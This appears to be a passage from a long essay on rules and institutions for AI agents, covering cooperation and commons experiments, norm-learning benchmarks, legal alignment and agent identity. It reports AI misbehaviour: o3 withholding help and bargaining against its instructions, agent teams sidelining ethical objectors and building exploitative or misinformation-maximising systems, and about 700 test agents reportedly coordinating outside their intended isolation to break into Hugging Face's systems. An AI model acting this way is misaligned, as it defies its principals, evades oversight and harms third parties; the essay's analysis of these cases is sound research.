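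There is strong evidence that o3 deliberately withheld help. In 39 per cent of the private notes it wrote each round, o3 used phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting itself first. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such phrases in the notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A selfish agent might bargain like this to get the pieces it needed, but o3 had instructions to maximise everybody's revenue. An agent that deliberately withholds help from colleagues it is supposed to help is not well-intentioned, so o3's failure cannot show that goodwill is insufficient.

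The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weak. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained such phrases, and in the original game it answered between 70 and 95 per cent of requests, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. It also did far worse when the system asked on its behalf than when it had to ask for itself. Unwillingness alone would not explain that, because it could have refused requests just as easily in the original game. With the system asking, o3-mini failed to hand in about two fifths of the tasks it had all the pieces for, which is not a refusal to help others. Perhaps the flood of automatic requests distracted it.

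The remedies don't separate the models neatly either. If the diagnosis were right, the bonus should help unwilling agents most, and the protocol should help incapable ones most. This fits o3, which almost tripled its output with the bonus. But GPT-5-mini, which the first test had classed as unwilling, gained more from the protocol. The protocol did better than the bonus for seven of the eight models. Some of the differences are small, and each figure is an average of only five runs, but the protocol's success is still striking because it only explained what cooperating meant and nobody enforced it.

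The researchers also hid the agents' earnings from one another. This more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's tiny output and raised o3-mini's by 29 per cent, perhaps because these agents had been comparing themselves with the others. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the change also removed public announcements and each agent's memory of its own notes.

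Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 come closest to being well-intentioned agents. They answered most requests and did not try to bargain, yet they completed only 79 and 65 per cent of the possible tasks. The protocol raised these figures by two and four percentage points. When the system made requests for them, they reached 99 and 91 per cent, so they fell short mainly because they did not ask for everything they needed, or did not ask soon enough. This standing arrangement helped them more than telling them what to do or paying them.

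Coordination also became harder as the group grew. With 20 agents, the perfect policy completed about 400 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 73 per cent of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51 per cent.

Yadav and colleagues also claim that more capable models are not more cooperative. They found almost no correlation between a model's output in the game and its rating in a public comparison of chatbots. But eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and all eight date from 2025. The experiment gives stronger evidence that willing agents can achieve at least a fifth less than they could, even when helping one another requires no sacrifice.

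### When each agent serves one household

Loyal agents, such as the twenty fishing families, can ruin a resource they share. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four AI agents that each managed one household's electricity and drew on a shared energy reserve.

Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and has a surplus of 7.25 from the day, so it is 2.75 short. Together, the four households are 11 kWh short, and they can draw on the reserve to cover this. The reserve replenishes itself like a fish stock. If it contains *S* and can hold at most *K*, it gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) in a round, where *r* is its growth rate. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty and reaches its maximum, *rK*/4, when it is half full. The researchers set *K* to 60 kWh and varied *r* so that the maximum gain per round ranged from 9.17 to 13.75 kWh.

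The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. They warned it that drawing heavily on the reserve could leave the group with less later, but didn't ask it to protect the reserve. The agents could not talk to one another or see what the others were taking. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this.

The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, counting only shortfalls. Each figure for a model averages ten runs with four copies of that model.

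| Demand as a share of the most the reserve can replace | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| 120%, with more reasoning | 46% | 10% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could keep up with demand, but ran it down once it could not. At 120 per cent, with the usual amount of reasoning, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to rely on the public grid, and they drew at least 93 per cent of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

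They could have avoided this by using slightly less electricity. At 120 per cent, demand exceeded the maximum the reserve could replace each round by 1.83 kWh. If we ignore wear on the storage, each household only had to save about half a kilowatt-hour, less than 5 per cent of what it used at night.

The researchers' calculations suggest that the models' loyalty to their own households was not enough to cause the damage to the common reserve. The models behaved as if they cared too little about those households' future. The researchers worked out roughly what purely self-interested agents would do if they planned properly. If each agent values the next round at 95 per cent of the present one, it takes little enough that the reserve survives, even in the harshest condition. At 90 per cent, such agents drain it about as badly as Grok-4.3 did. The comparison is not exact, because the calculations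 consider only agents that follow a fixed policy for ever.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the experiment cannot show whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or failed to coordinate. The last row of the table offers a clue, since Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46 to 10 per cent when its agents reasoned for longer, without new rules or different goals. The other two models did not improve.

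A rule might still have helped. A limit of about 2.3 kWh per household would have kept withdrawals within what the reserve could replace, and an agent that was bad at planning could have followed it without forecasting. This is the kind of case in which Raz thought authority was justified. But none of the groups had such a rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed it. Some outside evidence comes from a 2024 study by Piatti and co-authors, which, according to Yadav and colleagues, found that agents managed shared resources better when their instructions included an explicit moral principle, such as considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

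### When a team behaves worse than one agent

AI agents trained to refuse harmful requests, as Anthropic's Claude models are, may still be less scrupulous in a team than alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams.

In ten of the jobs, a consultancy was asked for a business plan, and each job resembled a case in which a United States agency had taken action against an organisation or individual. In the other two, a software team was asked to build a system. One was for recommending news, where false stories attracted more readers. The other was for choosing which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending her home.

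Every result was scored on business success and on ethics. In the consultancy, an AI grader compared the plans with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the software jobs, the ethics score depended on how many false articles the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how many points out of 100 a team's average score was above or below a single agent's, for two versions of Claude.

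| Job | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News recommendations | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

Teams of Opus 4.1 agents were more successful at business and less ethical than single agents in all three settings. Human raters, who did not know which plans came from teams, also rated the teams' consultancy plans as less ethical, giving them 38 points on average compared with 72 for the single agents' plans. Single agents refused more often, which earned them high ethics scores, but refusals account for only about a fifth of the gap.

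In one consultancy job, the client was an imaginary bank that profited most from poorer customers who refinanced their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to help the bank target these customers and proposed fairer loans instead. A team of agents produced a plan to find them by postcode and keep them in debt for longer. Some members raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding paperwork to defend the plan against regulators.

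Shen and colleagues read the teams' messages to find out how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised objections, while those with narrow roles, such as preparing financial projections, did their part without considering the project as a whole. Agents that wanted to continue ignored the objectors and then stopped emailing them. On the news job, one agent had written its own fairly balanced algorithm, but it approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and didn't point out that the two conflicted.

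This resembles the unilateralist's curse. If five agents each independently refuse a harmful job 80 per cent of the time, and any willing agent can do it without the others, the job goes ahead 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. Copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, which reduces the effect, but a refusal still achieves little when the other agents can work around it.

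These teams failed even though they had rules. The consultancies had managers, assigned roles and lists of who could email whom, and the software teams needed a colleague's approval for their work. But the consultancies had no rule that somebody had to answer an objection before the work continued. Changing the organisation's structure made little difference. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, some hierarchical and others flat, with 3 to 16 agents. They also report that simple review steps did not close the gap.

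The gap between teams and single agents is not universal either. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis job, although the teams were organised the same way as before. On the news job, Opus 4.5 was more ethical than Opus 4.1, but the gap between its teams and its single agents was just as large. OpenAI's models showed no overall gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams did worse at business than its single agents, often because they could not send emails in the right format.

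So improving the individual agents only sometimes makes the team behave well. The jobs were designed to set profit against ethics, so they show what can happen to a conscientious model in a team, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

### When agents make their own rules

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents cooperated although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and intended each to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and developed conventions. To find out more about how OpenAI was evaluating them, about 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

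These agents seem to have solved the kind of problem that many of the teams in the experiments failed to solve. No designer gave them roles or a protocol. Like the fishers of Alanya, they worked out an arrangement among themselves, and Törnberg thinks it let them do things that isolated agents probably could not have done. So AI agents can create norms without being told to, at least in some circumstances, but a single incident cannot show how common those circumstances are.

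It also shows that coordination can succeed and still do harm. Good conventions make a group more effective at whatever it is doing, which here included breaking into another company's systems. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether well-intentioned agents would fail without rules. We can't assume that the other 500 or so agents had better intentions, since they may have had no chance to join in.

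Drawing on the economist Douglass North's distinction between formal rules and informal norms, Törnberg argues that people who design institutions for AI agents have to consider the practices agents will develop themselves. The formal arrangement at OpenAI was for each agent to work alone, but the agents' own conventions replaced it.

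## How would AI agents know the rules, and who should make them?

An AI agent that wants to follow the rules still has to find out what they are. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagine an agent that buys goods for a large retailer. It chooses among perhaps thousands of suppliers, so nobody can check every decision. The retailer has told it to consider price, quality and reliability.

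The agent then learns that a long-standing supplier may not have paid its taxes. Many people on social media may have made the accusation, or a lower court may have found the supplier guilty. On another day, a local elected official urges the retailer to drop a supplier. The official may allege that the supplier treats its workers unfairly, or may resent it for opposing his re-election. The agent's instructions don't specify whether it should consider any of this.

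### Why training may not settle the question

A developer could train the agent to value fairness and respect for the law, but here respect for the law is a reason to drop a tax evader, while fairness is a reason to wait until the courts have finished with the case. Communities also differ. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest that one community might want agents to avoid a supplier whose salesperson insults a racial group, while another might think a salesperson's opinions are irrelevant to business.

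No employer can foresee every situation, so a longer list of instructions would not solve the problem. A human buyer fills the gaps in her instructions by using her knowledge of what people around her would accept. She knows without being told that "find the cheapest" doesn't include stolen goods. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems need the same ability to predict how a community would respond to their conduct, whatever its norms are.

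Norms also change after training ends. Some researchers have trained agents on children's stories to teach them how people behave, but *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that such stories may contain norms that people have since abandoned. An agent trained on them could help those norms persist.

One response is to train agents to use good judgement instead of following fixed rules. According to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), rules "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new ones. That is a good reason to give the purchasing agent some discretion. But the agent can't work out by judgement alone whether retailers in this town treat a conviction as final while the supplier is appealing, because that is a fact about the community, like which side of the road people drive on.

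### Knowing the rule and keeping it

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes two qualities that an agent needs. Normative competence is the ability to predict what a community will punish, including through criticism or lost business, and to adjust to it. Normative compliance means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A well-intentioned agent may be compliant without being competent. For example, it might drop an innocent supplier because it mistakenly believes that the community expects it to act on rumours.

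The essay defines competence formally, using these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | A classification that labels each action in each situation as permissible or not | Whether a retailer may keep a supplier that is appealing a tax conviction |
| σ | How each agent responds to violations it sees | How likely customers are to go elsewhere |
| π* | Everyone's behaviour when they act on *C* and σ | What the town's retailers and customers normally do |
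| θ | The combination (*C*, σ, π*) | The rules and habits of one town |
| μ | A probability distribution over possible values of θ | The towns where the agent might have to work |

The function *C*: *S* × *A* → {0, 1} assigns one of two labels to each action in each situation. The behaviour π* is an equilibrium. The agent doesn't know θ, so it starts with beliefs about θ and revises them as it sees what people do and punish. It is "ε normatively competent" with respect to μ if the value it achieves, including both ordinary gains and expected punishments, is within ε of what an agent that knew θ would achieve.

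Suppose the purchasing agent will meet 40 kinds of case. In each, the community would punish it either for keeping the supplier or for dropping it, and the agent has no idea which. Each mistake costs £500. If it can learn only by being punished, it will get about 20 cases wrong the first time and finish £10,000 behind an agent that knew the rules. However intelligent it is, its ε cannot be smaller than that. If it could pay somebody £10 a case for the answer, it would finish only £400 behind.

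A separate measure, sanction regret, tracks compliance. It counts the punishable actions an agent takes beyond those in the equilibrium π*, with later actions counting for less. Suppose a supplier offers the agent a bribe for a new contract, and the agent can hide the payment. If the agent accepts ten such bribes, its sanction regret rises by up to ten, even if it loses no money.

In an equilibrium nobody gains by breaking a rule, so a competent agent would normally comply out of self-interest. But it may not comply if it finds a kind of violation the community is not prepared to detect. Goodwill would prevent the bribes, but it would not provide the answers to the 40 cases.

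### What "silly rules" taught researchers

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) studied whether silly rules can help a group of artificial agents keep up its useful ones. They called a rule silly if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit. They took an example from the Awá of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used 9. One man is mocked for making unusually long arrows with bright feathers. A machine that copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would break the same rules he does.

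Such rules can still be useful, because they let people see how willing their neighbours are to enforce rules in general. Suppose belonging to a group is worthwhile only if most members punish violations, and 60 per cent of them do. A newcomer who watches five members respond to violations has about a 68 per cent chance of seeing a majority punish. If there are four silly rules for every important one, she might see 25 responses in the same period, which would raise that chance to about 85 per cent and make her less likely to leave a good group by mistake.

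Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea by simulating groups of 100 agents. When members became wrongly pessimistic about how many others would punish, groups with many silly rules were less likely to collapse, provided the rules placed little burden on members. When the number of punishers really had fallen too low, those groups broke up sooner, which was better for their members. At the highest burden shown, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

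Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, then used agents that learned by trial and error. The agents collected berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and after 100 steps the poison cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. Agents could also punish one another. An agent that broke a taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever punished it gained 15 points.

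Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. A taboo on that berry helped them learn, and adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped more. Agents with both taboos eventually ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one, although twice as many colours were forbidden. They also became more reliable at not punishing innocent agents, apparently because they had more practice. But the extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training.

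These experiments, published by 2022, were about how agents learn to enforce rules. Their designers supplied the rules, and the berry game even marked the offenders. The purchasing agent has to work out the rule for itself, and researchers have only recently tested whether AI agents can do this.

### Can today's agents work out a hidden rule?

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI newcomer into simulated places, such as a café, where the other characters already follow a hidden rule. The 50 rules are arbitrary, so a model cannot know them from its training. A rule might forbid a particular exit, for example, or require people to queue in a zigzag. Whenever anyone breaks the rule, a red cross appears on them for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it once.

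| Newcomer | Completed the task without breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human performance on each rule | 88.0% |

The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because it takes the best of about four people for each of 25 rules. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's two results is more informative. Telling it the rule more than doubled its score, so most of its failures came from not knowing what the community expected. Many well-intentioned people in a foreign country make mistakes for the same reason.

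The models learned mainly from their own punishments. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that nobody was allowed within six squares of a member of another social group. It then saw other characters come that close 173 times without punishment, but gave up the belief only after being punished itself. Most people in the study said they learned by watching others, or from both watching others and their own punishments. A purchasing agent that learned like the models would have to wrong some suppliers before it knew how to treat them.

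In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins a debate between agents that share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others answer only "No response." A newcomer that only remembered earlier debates rarely learned the rule. Adding software designed to infer the rule and edit the newcomer's messages helped, but the newcomer then also copied habits that nobody enforced, such as one agent's preference for lower-case letters.

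Children copy pointless actions too, but they do it less when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the agents would also copy less by limiting answers to 200 words and giving some of the established agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet first. The newcomers kept copying, and with the model that had previously performed best, their accuracy and their success at following the rule both fell by more than half.

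Li and colleagues found less confusion of this kind. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model still followed six of the rules perfectly and never mistook the habit for the rule. This test was easier because it used only rules the model had already mastered. A red cross also identifies the offending act much more clearly than silence does. The purchasing agent would often have to learn from something closer to silence, such as a customer who stops ordering without explaining why.

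Gillian Hadfield co-authored all four of these studies, so tests by researchers with no stake in her theory would be useful. But the results do not favour AI agents, and they suggest that somebody should tell an agent the rule if it is much better at following rules than at discovering them.

### An institution that agents can ask

Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell left open in 2018 whether robots would need specialised legal institutions to resolve ambiguities for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay answers with a proposal for Model Specification Institutions, which would be classification institutions like the one that judged the miller's flour, but designed for AI agents to use. They would work as follows:

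1. A community sets rules for choosing the members, much as the law sets rules for choosing a jury.
2. The members meet in bodies such as citizens' assemblies, expert panels and digital juries, and decide what standards agents should follow.
3. They write these standards into a Model Specification Document.
4. The institution produces a dataset of examples of acceptable conduct and a reward model, which is a program that scores conduct against the standards. Developers can use both for training.
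5. An agent at work can consult the document or send a question to the institution over the internet. A human jury answers it, or a program predicts what such a jury would decide. The institution regularly checks these predictions against real cases.

A retailers' trade association could set up such an institution for its members. If its document required agents to ignore political pressure, the purchasing agent could work out for itself that it should not punish a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. The official's complaint about working conditions is harder to judge, because the right response depends on whether a court or regulator has confirmed it. The agent could look for a similar example in the dataset or ask the jury.

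In the tax case, a state could run an institution that tells agents whether a valid court judgment exists, so they could distinguish a conviction from an accusation on social media. This would not settle whether retailers should keep buying from the supplier during an appeal, but a jury could decide that for all the retailers in the town. The supplier would then at least know what to expect.

No jury could answer thousands of questions a day, so programs would have to answer most of them. Suppose a program's answer differs from the one a jury would have given in 4 per cent of cases. A jury that reconsidered 100 answers at random would find at least one error about 98 per cent of the time. But if the program goes wrong only on a kind of question that comes up once in a thousand, the same check would include such a question less than 10 per cent of the time. So an institution would also need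 to search for unusual cases and let people appeal.

### Could agents simply follow the law?

Societies already have institutions that write rules and settle disputes about them. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed "law-following AI" in 2025. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, 2026) surveys a broader field that includes this proposal and describes three ways to use law. Developers can design AI systems to obey legal rules, design them to apply lawyers' methods of interpretation, or use legal concepts as a model for making them reliable and trustworthy.

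The law does not generally impose duties on AI systems themselves. An agent could still act as if it were a person bound by the law, and refuse, for example, to make fraudulent claims about a product. Alternatively, legislatures could give agents legal duties of their own. Some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, fit AI systems poorly.

The main attraction of legal alignment is legitimacy. In a democracy, the law comes from public procedures that people can contest, whereas a company writes its own instructions for its model. But Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", and the purchasing case shows why it can't be more. It is usually legal either to buy from a supplier accused of tax evasion or to refuse, so an agent that considered only the law would still have to decide which to do.

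The agent would also have to know whose law to follow. The retailer, the supplier and the agent's servers may be in three different countries. Kolt and colleagues list each of these kinds of location as a possible basis for choosing, along with where the developer and anyone affected are located. They leave open who should have the power to decide.

Even when an agent knows which law applies, it may not know how to interpret it. Suppose a statute forbids retailers to buy from any firm "convicted of tax evasion", and a supplier has appealed against its conviction. An agent that follows the literal wording would stop buying immediately, while one that considers the statute's purpose might wait, because ruining a firm that turns out to be innocent would not help collect taxes. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could use lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as these, and reason from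 earlier cases. But lawyers disagree about which method is right, so two law-abiding agents could treat the same supplier differently until a court decided.

Bad laws are a more serious problem. Suppose a legislature orders retailers to stop buying from firms owned by an ethnic minority. Kolt and colleagues recommend following rules made through legitimate processes, and their list of relevant law includes constitutional and international law, which may forbid the order. Their approach helps where courts are independent and the constitution protects minorities. Elsewhere, an agent that follows the law would carry out the unjust order more thoroughly than people would.

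The Knight essay cites the economist Kaushik Basu's point that even a powerful state needs the cooperation of police, judges and ordinary citizens. If obedient agents replaced the buyers and clerks who would have objected, a bad government would need fewer people to cooperate.

Treating law as a minimum standard is a partial answer. If a law only forbids something, an agent with other values can obey it and do better than it requires. The conflict arises when a law requires a wrongful act. The agent could then decline to take part and tell the retailer why. Someone would still have to decide which laws an agent may refuse to follow, and that person would have power over legislatures as well as agents.

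### Who should control the rule-makers?

Madison thought that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. The same problem arises for whoever writes the rules for AI agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer creates universes for which "he alone is the lawgiver." That power mattered less when the universe was a chess program, but a developer whose agents buy goods for thousands of shops would be making rules for many people who never chose that developer.

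Suppose the company that developed the purchasing agent also owns the supplier accused of tax evasion. If that company also decides how much an accusation should count, it is judging its own case, and even a scrupulous company might favour its own business without noticing.

Kolt and colleagues add that developers often make important decisions about a model's principles with little public scrutiny. Some developers have asked the public for its views, but Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell object to letting developers choose whom to ask. Suppose 30 per cent of the population agree with a developer about some rule. If the developer picks a jury of 12, it can fill every seat with people who agree with it, whereas they would have a majority on a jury chosen by lot only about 4 per cent of the time.

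In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for outside control. A company can limit which files and accounts its agent can reach, but these limits do not establish whose legal authority the agent acts under or who is liable when it causes harm. They propose an independent legal registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against the relevant law while the agent worked, and the agent's authority could be revoked. But whoever ran the registry could stop any registered agent from working, and Blycha and colleagues list control of the registry as an open question.

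Madison's remedy was to divide power. For AI agents, one body could write the standards, separately chosen juries could apply them, and auditors appointed by neither could check the results. A developer could advise all of them on what its agents can do, but it would have no vote.

### What should people decide for themselves?

AI agents might eventually take part in making the rules. Kolt points out that they can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. If they were well-intentioned and better informed than people, not letting them decide might seem wasteful.

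One reason for people to keep the final say over a community's aims is that better information doesn't settle what those aims should be. An agent may be able to estimate how much tax a boycott would recover, but whether the town should give up some revenue to protect suppliers from false accusations depends on what its people are willing to accept. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that agents should at a minimum not displace people's power to determine their own norms and laws.

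Agents could take that power away without anyone intending it. Norms depend on what members of a community do and punish. If agents make most of the town's purchases and all avoid any supplier that has been accused of something, an accusation is enough to ruin a business, even if the townspeople never wanted that. Agents that learn from one another's behaviour would take this avoidance as evidence of the town's norms. An authority outside the agents, such as a jury of residents, could correct them.

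People could keep control of the aims and still let AI systems judge individual cases. Kolt cites research that explores AI judges and research that finds them unreliable. Even a fairly reliable judge may be a poor check on an agent built on the same model. Suppose the purchasing agent misjudges 5 per cent of cases, and its suppliers can appeal to an AI judge that is wrong equally often. As with the ten agents who voted earlier, how much an appeal helps depends largely on whether their errors are independent. In the last two rows of the table, something misleads the agent and every judge in the same 4 per cent of cases, and each errs separately in 1 per cent of the rest.

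| Who hears the appeal | Cases the agent gets wrong and the appeal does not correct |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% |
| One judge with independent errors | 0.25% |
| Three judges with independent errors, by majority | 0.04% |
| One judge that shares most of the agent's errors | 4% |
| Three judges that share most of the agent's errors | 4% |

Adding more copies of the same judge achieves almost nothing, and their agreement could make a wrong decision look well supported. Kolt warns that AI could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle, and a court system that ran on one model would be an extreme case of this. Judges built on different models would help if they made different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make the same ones. Human judges make many mistakes too, though probably not the same ones as the agent.

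### The case for developers and voluntary associations

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. If purchasing agents start to accept a new kind of bribe, their developer may be able to stop them within days. The developer also knows better than a legislature which instructions its model can follow, and it can give agents the same rules everywhere. A retailer that dislikes those rules may be able to use another company's agent.

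Governments can also misuse control over agents. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a law that requires every AI system to reprimand people for impolite speech. A state that could change every agent's instructions overnight would have a power that Madison never had to consider. Leaving the rules to several competing developers would at least divide that power.

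These are good arguments for letting developers respond to emergencies and write detailed instructions, but weaker ones for giving developers final authority. The retailer can choose another agent, but the supplier accused of tax evasion cannot choose which agent its customers use.

Voluntary associations avoid some of the problems of both. The retailers' association in the Knight essay can't force anyone to join. Its members accept its standards because they trust them, or because doing so is cheaper than supervising every agent themselves. A member that thinks the standards are bad can leave, and another association can try different ones. This resembles how the fishers of Alanya made their own rules, and it doesn't require threats from a state.

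But the fishers bore the consequences of their own rules. A retailers' association makes rules that also affect suppliers, who have no vote in it. The Knight essay describes a supplier that has won a court judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants its money before it delivers again. The association might tell its members' agents that they can safely ignore small suppliers like this one, just as Hadfield and Weingast's elite buyers could ignore the peasant.

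Retailers who cared about their suppliers would not want such a rule, but they might underestimate how badly a small firm needs the money. Giving suppliers seats in the association would help with this. If the retailers refused, the suppliers would need a public body to protect them with rules the association could not opt out of.

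## How could AI agents make agreements that hold?

Even with rules that protected suppliers, a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent would still work for different sides. Each would be loyal to its principal and could sometimes serve it better by breaking an agreement.

Suppose a haulier in Leeds and a haulier in Bristol each send a lorry to the other's city every Friday, and both lorries come home half empty. The firms' AI agents agree that each lorry will carry the other firm's pallets on its way home. Either agent could break the agreement by leaving the other firm's pallets in the depot and selling the space to a late customer. The table gives each firm's gain in hundreds of pounds, with the Leeds firm's gain first.

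| | Bristol carries the pallets | Bristol sells the space |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds carries the pallets | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Leeds sells the space | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the neighbours' ditch, so if both agents think only about this Friday, each firm gets £100 instead of £300. An agent that always kept its word would carry the pallets, but its firm would get nothing if the other agent didn't. It can't tell from a friendly message what kind of agent it is dealing with.

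### What human agreements take for granted

Two human hauliers would probably carry each other's pallets, because each knows where to find the other next week. Suppose a firm values next week's money at 90 per cent of this week's, and nobody will share lorries again with a firm that has cheated. Cheating earns the firm an extra £200 today but cuts its income from £300 to £100 a week from next week on. The lost income is worth £1,800 today, so the firm does much better by being honest.

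The threat works only if an agent keeps the same identity after it cheats. Törnberg points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents, which weakens institutions that rely on lasting identities and reputations. If the Leeds firm can delete an agent that has cheated and start another under a new name, it can cheat a new partner every Friday, making £500 each time and losing nothing.

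Other firms could protect themselves by making newcomers wait before they can share lorries. A one-week wait would cost the cheat £180 in today's money, slightly less than the £200 it gained. A two-week wait would cost it £342, making cheating unprofitable, but every honest newcomer would have to wait too.

Because agents can be copied, one person can run fifty that vouch for one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Copies also make it harder to know which agents to avoid. If one of forty copies cheats, the other thirty-nine may be just as likely to cheat, or they may have different instructions from different owners.

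An agent may behave differently after its firm reconfigures it, even though it keeps the same name. If the Bristol firm moves its agent to a cheaper model overnight, a thousand honest deliveries are weak evidence of how the agent will behave tomorrow.

An agent also has little to lose, because it owns no lorries or savings with which to pay damages and no court can imprison it. And it can act much faster than people can warn each other. Suppose word of a cheat takes ten minutes to spread, and an agent that sells space on hundreds of lorries makes a deal every two seconds. In that time it can cheat 300 partners and make £60,000 more than it would have honestly.

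Törnberg concludes that responsibility has to rest with an identifiable person or organisation that operates the agent, backed by records of what the agent did and which model it used. The Leeds firm still has its lorries, its bank account and a name its customers know after it deletes the agent. A fraudster can also set up a new company, but that takes longer than starting a new agent.

### Proving who an agent works for

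Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a person or firm that the law can hold responsible. Somebody verifies the identity of the person or firm and attaches it to the agent or its actions. The Bristol agent doesn't need to know the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only if something went wrong, as internet providers sometimes identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

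Identity binding stops a firm from escaping a complaint by deleting the agent. But a leak from the intermediary would expose many people at once, and Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They therefore think identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

An agent ID is more specific than a firm's name because it identifies one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. If the Leeds agent started a helper agent and the helper left the pallets behind, the IDs could connect the two. But IDs can be stolen. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that a data breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million of the agents' access tokens. Someone with a stolen token could cheat in another agent's name and leave that agent's owner to take the blame.

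Even when the Bristol agent knows whom to blame, it may not know whether the Leeds agent is likely to deliver. A certificate could help by providing a claim about the Leeds agent that others can check. For example, an auditor might certify that the Leeds agent has no means of selling space it has already promised. The Bristol agent would have to check that the certificate belonged to the agent it was dealing with, and that nobody had reconfigured that agent since the audit.

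A careless certifier can do more harm than good. According to Chan and colleagues, a company called TRUSTe claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This can happen if dishonest sites are keener than honest ones to look respectable. Suppose 10 out of 100 agents are dishonest, and 8 of them buy a certificate that anyone can get, while only 18 of the 90 honest agents buy one. Then 8 of the 26 certified agents, or 31 per cent, are dishonest, compared with 10 per cent of all agents.

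### Recording what happened

When the pallets fail to arrive, the firms need to find out why. The Leeds agent may have sold the space on its own initiative, a manager may have approved the sale, or a customer may have tricked the agent with a malicious message. Each explanation makes a different party responsible, and an innocent firm needs a record to prove which one is true.

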